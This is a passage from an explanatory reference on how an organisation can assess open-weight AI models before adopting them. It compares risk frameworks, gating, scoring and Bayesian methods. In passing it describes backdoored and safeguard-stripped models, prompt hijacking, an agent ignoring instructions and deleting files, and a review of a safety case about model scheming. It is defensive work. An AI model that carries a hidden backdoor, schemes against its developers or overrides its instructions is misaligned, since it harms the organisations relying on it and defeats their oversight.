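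The pilots are useful trials of the method, but they aren't independent tests. Two members of the research team applied the framework, so the pilots don't test how well an outside assessor would manage with only the written instructions. The team also developed the grading criteria partly from the first set of interviews, then revised the interview questions after applying the criteria to the same system, so it's not surprising that the framework fitted the first case. The housing case came after those revisions, so it is a better test.

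Neither pilot included anyone from the affected communities, although they are one of the framework's six roles. For the housing system, these would be people who need housing, and they might notice errors that the agency's staff miss. In both pilots, the researchers could interview the system's developers, which an adopter of open weights can rarely do.

The experts' views are evidence of whether the framework looks reasonable to practitioners. Even if all six had approved of it without reservation, a random sample of that size would be compatible with only 61% of such experts approving:

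0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

The sample wasn't random either, because the researchers started with their own professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. None of the six had used the framework. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their evidence exploratory.

### Other attempts to combine behaviour with provenance

RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, spares adopters some of the assessment work by publishing a one-page report card for each model. The card grades the model from A to F, with separate grades for six areas. At launch, RiskRubric covered more than 40 models and updated the results monthly. Each model answered over 1,000 prompts that test reliability and over 200 designed to make it misbehave. Reviewers also check what the developer has published about the data, training and licence.

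The separate grades are more useful to the insurer than the overall one, because a model with excellent privacy and poor resistance to hijacking could get the same overall grade as a model with poor privacy and excellent resistance. A good security grade is also limited by the number of hostile prompts tested. If none of 200 succeeded, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be about 1.5%. The transparency grade depends on what developers disclose, which may be incomplete.

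*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers documentation, techniques for tracing models, and monitoring after release. It concentrates on misuse and accidents that become more likely or more serious when a developer publishes a model's weights. Release is difficult or impossible to reverse, and nobody can easily track where copies go or how people use them.

The framework leaves out loss of control and risks to society as a whole, because there is no substantial evidence that open weights make these worse than they are for proprietary models. That is sensible for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, but an adopter also needs to consider risks that open and closed models share. If an agent ignores its instructions and deletes the insurer's files, the insurer suffers the same loss whether or not a closed model would have done it too. The insurer should therefore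 use the framework for the additional risks of open release and assess the ordinary risks of agents separately.

Casper and colleagues organise technical safeguards by five stages of a model's life: training data selection, training, evaluation, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. Their scheme includes tests of deliberately altered models and methods for tracing a model's origins. It lists unsolved research problems, so an adopter can use it to find weaknesses in an assessment but can't follow it as a procedure.

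AIRS, a framework from a Johns Hopkins team, combines file checks with tests of behaviour. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses fixed rules to turn evidence into scores. It grades provenance from 0 for an untracked model to 3 for a signed one.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Evidence | Order | Result | Published testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
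| Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance, with Model Risk Bench | Signatures, tests of harmful behaviour, tracing tools | Identity before behaviour | Risks in five categories, with measurements and controls | Scale AI's before-and-after tests of Nemotron models |
| Allied cyber agencies' guidance | Information about six parts of the supply chain | By component | Risks and mitigations | No measured effect on incidents |
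| CoSAI's risks and controls | Information about the AI supply chain | By risk | Controls for each risk | No measured effect on incidents |
| Asset-centric threat modelling | The system's design, and stated assumptions about hidden parts | Assets before attacks | A list of threats to each asset | No measured effect on incidents |
| Kim and colleagues' assurance framework | Interviews, data, code, models and documents | People, then evidence, then grades | One of four overall grades, with recommendations | Two pilots and six expert interviews |
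| RiskRubric | Prompt tests and published documentation | All areas separately | Letter grades from A to F | The models' results, but no measured effect on incidents |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Documentation, tracing and monitoring after release | Begins by identifying risks | A way for developers to manage open release | No measured effect on incidents |

Most of these frameworks are compatible. The insurer could first verify the files, as Microsoft and NVIDIA advise, then use the agencies' six components to find missing information and record its assumptions about the parts it can't inspect. It could use Kim and colleagues' questions to find out whether the clerks want the system and whether the system does the job better than they do. Doing everything in every framework would cost a lot and repeat many checks, so an assessment of a few pages might be enough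 for a model that summarises letters on an isolated machine.

### Do the frameworks prevent incidents?

There is almost no evidence on whether these frameworks reduce incidents. None of the frameworks in the table comes with data showing that organisations that use it have fewer incidents, or that models with good results cause fewer incidents than models with bad ones. The frameworks may well help, since many of their individual checks work. For example, comparing hashes does detect an altered file. But a framework made of good checks can still omit an important one or take so long that staff skip it.

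The problem is common among tools for responsible AI. Kim and colleagues cite a review by Kuehnert and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of these tools had not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective in practice. Kim and colleagues' framework also assumes that a better process leads to a better system. This premise is widely accepted, but they don't try to prove it, because they say that would take long-term studies in many fields.

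A simple comparison of organisations that do and don't use a framework could easily mislead. Organisations that choose to use one are probably more careful in other ways, which would make the framework look better than it is. They may also notice and report more of their incidents, which would make it look worse. METR's catalogue of incidents has the same problem.

Kim and colleagues describe the study they would need, in which researchers assign the framework at random, help organisations carry out its recommendations and follow the systems over time. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of deployments normally have a serious incident in a year and the framework halves that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 deployments in each group:

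n ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

If a framework reduced incidents from 1% to 0.5% of deployments, a study would need about 4,700 deployments in each group to detect the difference. Backdoors in real use seem to be much rarer than that, so no study of a practical size is likely to show whether a framework prevents them.

An easier experiment could at least measure whether assessors find known problems. Researchers could give assessors models with planted faults, such as a compressed copy that no longer works, a false statement about the parent model, or a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's. Half would use the framework and half their own judgement, with the same time limit. If the framework raised the share of faults found from 60% to 80%, about 80 independent assessments in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Anthropic's experiment with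 a hidden objective shows that researchers can run such exercises, although it did not compare frameworks.

Until somebody does this, the insurer can use the frameworks as checklists but has no basis for converting a grade into a probability. An A from RiskRubric or the top grade in Kim and colleagues' scheme doesn't mean the chance of an incident is 1%, or even that it is half the chance for a model one grade lower.

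## How can the evidence be combined into one decision?

By the end of an assessment, the insurer might have a matching hash, a good score for summaries and a poor one for resisting hijacking, but not know which model wrote the training answers. It must then choose whether to adopt the model, adopt it with restrictions or reject it. It can combine the evidence into that decision in four main ways: gates that a model must pass in order, a weighted score, a calculation of probabilities, or a written argument that cites the evidence.

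### Gates

A gate is a requirement that a model must meet however well it does on other criteria. For example, Microsoft and NVIDIA's rule of "provenance before behavior" requires a model to pass an identity check before it is tested.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a software gate between public repositories and an organisation's own systems. The software checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor a trial run. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records the reasons.

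In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the files and lists what is missing and how the team could fix it, for instance by converting the weights to a safer format. If a trial load in isolation starts unexpected programs or contacts an outside address, the gate blocks the model.

Quarantine is useful for third-party models because their records are often incomplete. If the insurer could only pass or fail a model, it would have to reject most open-weight models or accept files it knows little about.

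The design is still a proposal. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops, how much delay it causes and how often it stops harmless files, but they have no results yet. They also accept that scanning files can't fully detect backdoors.

Mistakes at separate gates add up. If each of five independent gates wrongly stops 5% of good models, together they stop 23%:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

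A gate also doesn't account for how narrowly a model passes. If the limit for hijacking is 1%, models with rates of 0.9% and 0.01% both pass, although the first is hijacked 90 times as often.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score keeps that detail. The assessor scores each kind of evidence, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the insurer gives behaviour 70% of the weight and provenance 30%, and sets a pass mark of 60 out of 100.

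| Model | Behaviour | Provenance | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous upload | 95 | 0 | 66.5 |
| Signed and documented model | 55 | 90 | 65.5 |

The anonymous upload passes and even scores higher than the documented model, although the insurer doesn't know who made it or whether anybody altered it. Its good behaviour score has made up for its unknown origin. This makes no sense as a judgement of risk, because writing good summaries doesn't make a model less likely to have a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model could have earned a similar behaviour score, since it handled all 50 ordinary test prompts correctly.

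Changing the weights only shifts the problem to other models. If provenance counted for 70%, the anonymous upload would fail with a total score of 28.5, but a model with a provenance score of 90 would pass with 63 even if its behaviour score were 0.

An average is reasonable when all the numbers help answer the same question. For example, Cisco's fingerprinting kit averages five measurements of how similar two models' weights are. Chang and colleagues use this average to rank models by similarity and don't treat it as a probability. If the insurer wants one score to rank several candidates, it should first set a minimum for behaviour and another for provenance.

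Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, object to single scales more generally. Two of them had earlier published a five-level maturity model for software engineering with AI, but after interviewing 18 senior practitioners, the team concluded that such a scale hides more than it reveals. They replaced it with eight dimensions, including how much authority an AI agent has, how the organisation checks its work and how well the surrounding system contains it. A higher level on a dimension isn't better in itself. The team hypothesises, but has not yet tested, that problems come from mismatches between dimensions, such as when an agent has a lot of authority and few checks on its work.

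### Fixed rules instead of an average

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, by three researchers at the University of Southampton, avoids averaging by using fixed rules. Anyone who enters the same scores under the same version of the rules gets the same result. The assessment has six steps:

1. **Collect the evidence.** The assessor gathers records that others can inspect, such as lists of software dependencies, scan reports, signatures and access settings. The researchers call all of these artefacts, which is broader than the sense used elsewhere in this reference. A supplier's description of its own good practice doesn't count.
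2. **Score the controls.** The framework has 62 controls, or protective measures, each with a score from 0 to 3. For a model's provenance, 0 means untracked, 1 stated, 2 documented and 3 cryptographically signed. In the researchers' experiments, a control with no visible evidence got 0.
3. **Calculate the strength of each mitigation.** MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists mitigations for attack techniques. The framework links each mitigation to controls that are mandatory and to others that can substitute for one another. The mitigation's strength is the lower of two numbers: the score of the weakest mandatory control and the score of the strongest substitute.
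4. **Apply the rules.** Software uses a fixed version of ATLAS to generate rules that give each technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, feasibility is 3, the highest level. For a feasibility of 0, every core mitigation needs a strength of 3 and every optional one at least 2.
5. **Add the impact.** The system's owner grades the damage a successful attack would do, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe).
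6. **Keep an audit trail.** The report links each result to the rule, scores and records behind it, and gives a hash of the exact version of the rules.

Suppose that checking a model's origin is a core mitigation with two mandatory controls, version pinning and provenance. A model scores 3 for version pinning, 3 for the best substitute control and 0 for provenance. The scores average 2, but under the rules the mitigation's strength is 0 and the feasibility of the attack is 3, so high scores for the other controls can't make up for the missing provenance.

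The researchers also verified the rules formally. They used a solver, a program that searches for any combination of scores that would break a stated property, and it found none in 302 checks. For the version of the rules they checked, this proves four things:

- every result stays on the scale from 0 to 3;
- every combination of scores produces a result for every technique;
- when more than one rule applies, the software picks the one with the highest feasibility;
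- improving a control never raises the feasibility of an attack.

Ordinary testing could hardly establish this, since even 15 controls with four possible scores each have more than a billion combinations.

The proof covers the logic of the rules but not how well they describe real attacks. People still decide what each score means, which controls are mandatory, which mitigations are core and how much damage an attack would do, and these choices can determine the outcome. The researchers assessed five open-source software projects, then recalculated the results as if eight controls had the top score. With their usual settings, an index that adds up feasibility times impact fell by 7% to 18%. When they made every linked control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result for all 54 techniques, both before and after the eight scores were raised.

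Because the index is a weighted score, it can also obscure the most severe risk. It fell for every project, but the most severe technique in each remained as severe as before.

Assessors can disagree about the scores too. Two people who scored 15 controls for each of two projects gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, and their scores were within one level of each other in 29. The researchers think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, and a single 0 for a mandatory control can raise feasibility to the maximum.

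An adopter of models faces two further gaps. The experiments covered only controls visible in a public code repository, which didn't include a model's provenance or tests for backdoors. Some controls also measure only whether an organisation runs tests. For example, routine automated jailbreak testing earns a 3 even if the model fails every time. The insurer would therefore have to add its own test results, but the framework deliberately gives no probability of an attack with which to combine them.

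### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change an estimate. Let p be the probability of a problem before the test, a the share of models with the problem that pass, and b the share of models without the problem that pass. Then

probability of the problem after a pass = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

All the inputs below are illustrative. Start with tampering, meaning that somebody altered the file after the publisher released it. Suppose this has happened to 0.1% of files. Tampered models pass the behavioural tests 95% of the time, because the tests rarely include the trigger, and clean models pass 99% of the time:

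(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096%

The insurer has run all its tests and learned almost nothing about tampering. Now take safeguards lost through fine-tuning. Suppose this has happened to 30% of fine-tuned models, that 5% of those still pass the safety tests, and that 90% of models with intact safeguards pass:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

Here the same effort has cut the probability by more than 90%. A valid signature from the publisher has the opposite pattern. If all untampered files have one, and only 0.1% of tampered files do because an attacker has stolen the key, then a valid signature is strong evidence against tampering. It is no evidence about the safeguards, because the publisher signs its model whether or not training weakened them.

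| Evidence | Probability of tampering | Probability of lost safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 30% |
| Passed behavioural tests | 0.096% | 2.3% |
| Failed behavioural tests | 0.5% | 80% |
| Valid signature | 0.0001% | 30% |

The insurer needs both behavioural tests and a signature. It should give the tests the most weight when judging whether a model has lost its safeguards, and the signature the most weight when judging whether the model has been tampered with, because each is strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on the other.

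The ratio a/b, known as the likelihood ratio, matters most. The closer it is to 1, the less a pass changes the estimate. It is 0.96 for tampering and 0.056 for lost safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the problem, to measure how well a test detects it. Developers often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the resulting detection rate.

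The insurer could run its safety tests on 20 abliterated models from Hugging Face. If 19 failed, its estimate of a would be 5%, though with so few models the true value could be as high as 25%. If it were that high, a pass would leave an 11% probability that the model had lost its safeguards. The insurer could also plant its own backdoor, as ProjectDiscovery did for $8, but an attacker's backdoor might be much harder to detect.

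A test that catches most unsafe models can still be poor evidence if acceptable models often fail it too. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns that each break 90% of unsafe models. The first also breaks 10% of acceptable models, and the second breaks 85% of them. Surviving the first campaign once lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, while surviving the second five times lowers them by a factor of less than eight.

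The insurer can combine several results by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the results are independent. For example, it might run a second set of safety tests with the same pass rates as the first. If the two sets are independent, a second pass lowers the probability of lost safeguards from 2.3% to 0.13%. If the second set only rewords the first, the probability stays close to 2.3%, and multiplying would greatly understate the risk.

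Kaur also bases the acceptable level of risk on how bad each mistake would be. If adopting a bad model would be L times as bad as unnecessarily delaying a good one, the organisation should adopt only when the odds of a problem are at most 1 to L. After the safety tests, the odds that the model has lost its safeguards are 1 to 42, so adoption makes sense if L is 42 or less.

This standard is hard to reach by testing alone when harms are rare. If L is 100 and the starting odds are even, it takes about 915 clean tests to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, and about 92,000 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%.

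### A written safety argument

A written safety argument, often called a safety case, starts from a claim such as "this model is acceptable for summarising public documents on an isolated machine". The writer breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence and remaining doubts for each. A hash supports the claim that nobody altered the file, for example, and the firewall settings support the claim that the model can't send data out. The argument can also include facts that can't sensibly be expressed as numbers, such as a supplier's refusal to name its teacher model.

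Good writing can make weak evidence look strong, so someone other than the writer should review the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers' intentions. For each claim, the reviewers considered whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison in Bayes' rule without the numbers.

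The two people who weighed the evidence this way found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular awareness-related behaviours in the tests. They found only weak support for the broader claim that the model lacks the stealth of a top human in real use. They found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were not directly useful.

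*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) assigns numbers to the individual claims. In its example, a vision component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides confidence in the performance claim into belief (0.9558), disbelief (0.0434) and uncertainty (0.0008). The uncertainty is 2 / (number of trials + 2), so after only 20 trials it would be about 9%. That formula accounts only for sample size, so the researchers add uncertainty by hand when they doubt the data's quality. Anyone using the method would also have to add uncertainty by hand for tests that probably don't include a backdoor's trigger.

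The insurer doesn't have to rely on one method:

| Method | Where the insurer could use it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Malicious code, altered files, legal bans | Good models that fail by mistake |
| Weighted score | Ranking models that have passed every gate | Strengths that hide unrelated weaknesses |
| Probabilities | Lost safeguards, hijacking, vulnerable code | Related tests counted as independent |
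| Written argument | Explaining the whole decision and its open doubts | Claims broader than their evidence |

### One model, two jobs

Suppose an engineer at the insurer finds PlainText-8B, a fictional model, on Hugging Face. According to its model card, the uploader fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model is unsigned, and nobody at the insurer recognises the uploader's account. One department wants the model to summarise published court rulings and regulations. Later, a development team wants to use it as a coding agent, with credentials for the company's code and cloud accounts.

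The first gate is the same for both jobs. The weights are in a format that stores only numbers, a scan finds no malicious code, and the model contacts nothing when the insurer loads it on an isolated machine. The uploader has published nothing to prove the file is unaltered, so the insurer quarantines it and records its integrity as an open risk. The model then passes the competence and safety tests.

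For simplicity, this example uses the probabilities from the illustrative calculation, 0.096% for tampering and 2.3% for lost safeguards. Suppose using PlainText-8B for either job is worth $3,000 a year more than using the best signed alternative. The damage figures are also invented, and they assume that every problem causes the full damage within the year.

| | Summarising public documents | Coding agent with credentials |
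|---|---|---|
| Damage from tampering | $5,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected loss from tampering | $5 | $9,600 |
| Damage from lost safeguards | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from lost safeguards | $23 | $1,200 |
| Total expected loss | $28 | $10,800 |
| Extra value of the model | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Decision | Adopt with restrictions | Reject as proposed |

Both columns have the same file and evidence, but the exposure differs. A summariser with no tools, secrets or network connection can do little harm beyond misleading a reader, who can check the original document. A coding agent with credentials could give an attacker access to the company's systems.

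The decision on the summariser includes three restrictions: the model stays on the isolated machine, handles only public documents and goes into use in stages. If somebody later gives it claims letters, the $5,000 estimate no longer applies.

The development team could reduce its exposure by giving the agent no credentials, having it work on a copy of the code and having a developer review every change. The agent might then do at most $100,000 of damage through tampering, and the total expected loss would be about $1,300. That is acceptable as long as the extra reviewing doesn't reduce the model's value by more than about $1,700. The team could also download the original model from Meta, check its hashes and fine-tune it itself, so that it wouldn't depend on the anonymous uploader.

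Good results from the summariser would not justify giving the agent more freedom. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a similar problem for self-driving vehicles moved to new operating conditions. In its numerical example, 1,000 trouble-free scenarios in the old conditions provided about as much evidence as 120 in the new ones. Summarising and coding are probably less alike than two sets of driving conditions, so the insurer should expect even less of the evidence to carry over.

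### When the record and the fingerprint disagree

Now suppose a fingerprint comparison matches PlainText-8B most closely with one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which DeepSeek also built on Llama 3.1. The card doesn't mention DeepSeek. The uploader may have lied, made a mistake or started from somebody else's mislabelled copy, or the fingerprint may be wrong.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of which source to believe. Assume, for illustration, that 10% of such cards name the wrong parent. If the card is wrong, the comparison reports a conflict 95% of the time, and if the card is right, it does so 2% of the time. The probability that the card is wrong is then

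(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 84%

That is high enough to investigate but too low to accuse the uploader of anything.

The insurer can then compare the models more precisely. All three descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so the insurer can subtract that model's weights from each of them and compare the differences. If PlainText-8B contains the changes that DeepSeek's training made, the card is almost certainly incomplete. The insurer can also ask the uploader for the training script and the hash of the starting model.

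If the conflict remains, the insurer should record both possible parents and test for the known flaws of both. Cisco treats unclear cases as unrelated and relies on later reviews and audits to catch missed links, but this assessment may be the insurer's last check. Cisco warns that people can hide a parent by rewriting the metadata, replacing the tokenizer or making several successive changes, so a plausible model card shouldn't outweigh a strong match between weights.

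DeepSeek's involvement would matter more for the coding agent, because of CrowdStrike's findings about insecure code. For either job, the insurer should also trust the other claims on the card less, particularly any test results it hasn't reproduced.

If the fingerprint matches no known model, it conflicts less with the card, because the true parent may be missing from the database or heavy pruning may have weakened the match. The insurer should then treat the ancestry as unverified, but has little reason to think the card is false.

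### What should reopen the assessment

Chang and colleagues point out that new prompts, document retrieval, a different host or remote updates can change a model's behaviour or dependencies while its ancestry stays the same. An annual review could therefore come many months too late, and the insurer should also reassess whenever particular events occur:

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Somebody fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model | File checks and all the behavioural tests |
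| A prompt, tool, document source or host changes | Tests of the whole system |
| The model gets credentials, private data or network access | The damage estimate, before granting the access |
| Somebody reports a flaw in a confirmed or suspected parent | Tests for that flaw, and its estimated probability |
| The uploader replaces the files or deletes the account | A search for the reason, and a comparison of the old and new files |
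| Errors or overrides rise clearly above the baseline | The fixed set of old documents, to help find the cause |
| A new attack or a larger fingerprint database appears | The checks it affects |

Written estimates make this quicker. Suppose researchers find backdoors in other models from the same account, and the insurer raises its initial probability of tampering from 0.1% to 10%. The same tests then lower it to 9.6%. The original proposal for the coding agent would now have an expected loss of nearly $1 million. The summariser's expected loss rises to about $500, which is still less than the model is worth, but the insurer might reasonably stop using it anyway, since the damage estimate could also be wrong and a signed alternative is available.

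### Are the numbers just guesses?

Many of the numbers are guesses, which is a serious objection. Nobody knows what share of uploaded models contain a backdoor, so an estimate of 0.1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with machine learning in safety-critical systems, notes that initial probabilities can be subjective, that evidence can be correlated or unrepresentative, and that using one probability model for an entire system is often impractical and fragile. A precise result such as 0.096% can also make a guess look like a measurement, and a manager who wants a particular model can pick numbers that favour it.

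But the insurer makes these guesses even if it never writes them down. If it gives credentials to an unsigned model, it is acting as though the probability of tampering, multiplied by the damage, is small enough to accept. Writing the numbers down lets a colleague dispute a particular one. Fixed rules, such as the Southampton framework's, avoid estimating probabilities but require other judgements, such as which controls are mandatory.

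The decision may also stay the same even if an estimate is very wrong. The summariser would be a bad choice only if the 0.096% probability of tampering were about 620 times too low, so a reviewer can approve it without knowing the exact figure. The answer for the coding agent is much less certain, because the agent would be a good choice if the same figure were about five times too high, which is entirely possible.

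*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends stating the assumptions behind such calculations, checking them against real data and varying them to see how the result changes. Kaur recommends fixing the decision criteria before testing, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result. The insurer could have two people estimate the initial probabilities separately, then calculate the outcome for each set of estimates. If both sets are reasonable but only one supports adoption, more calculation won't settle the decision, and the insurer should reduce the possible damage, by removing credentials or network access, until both sets give the same answer.
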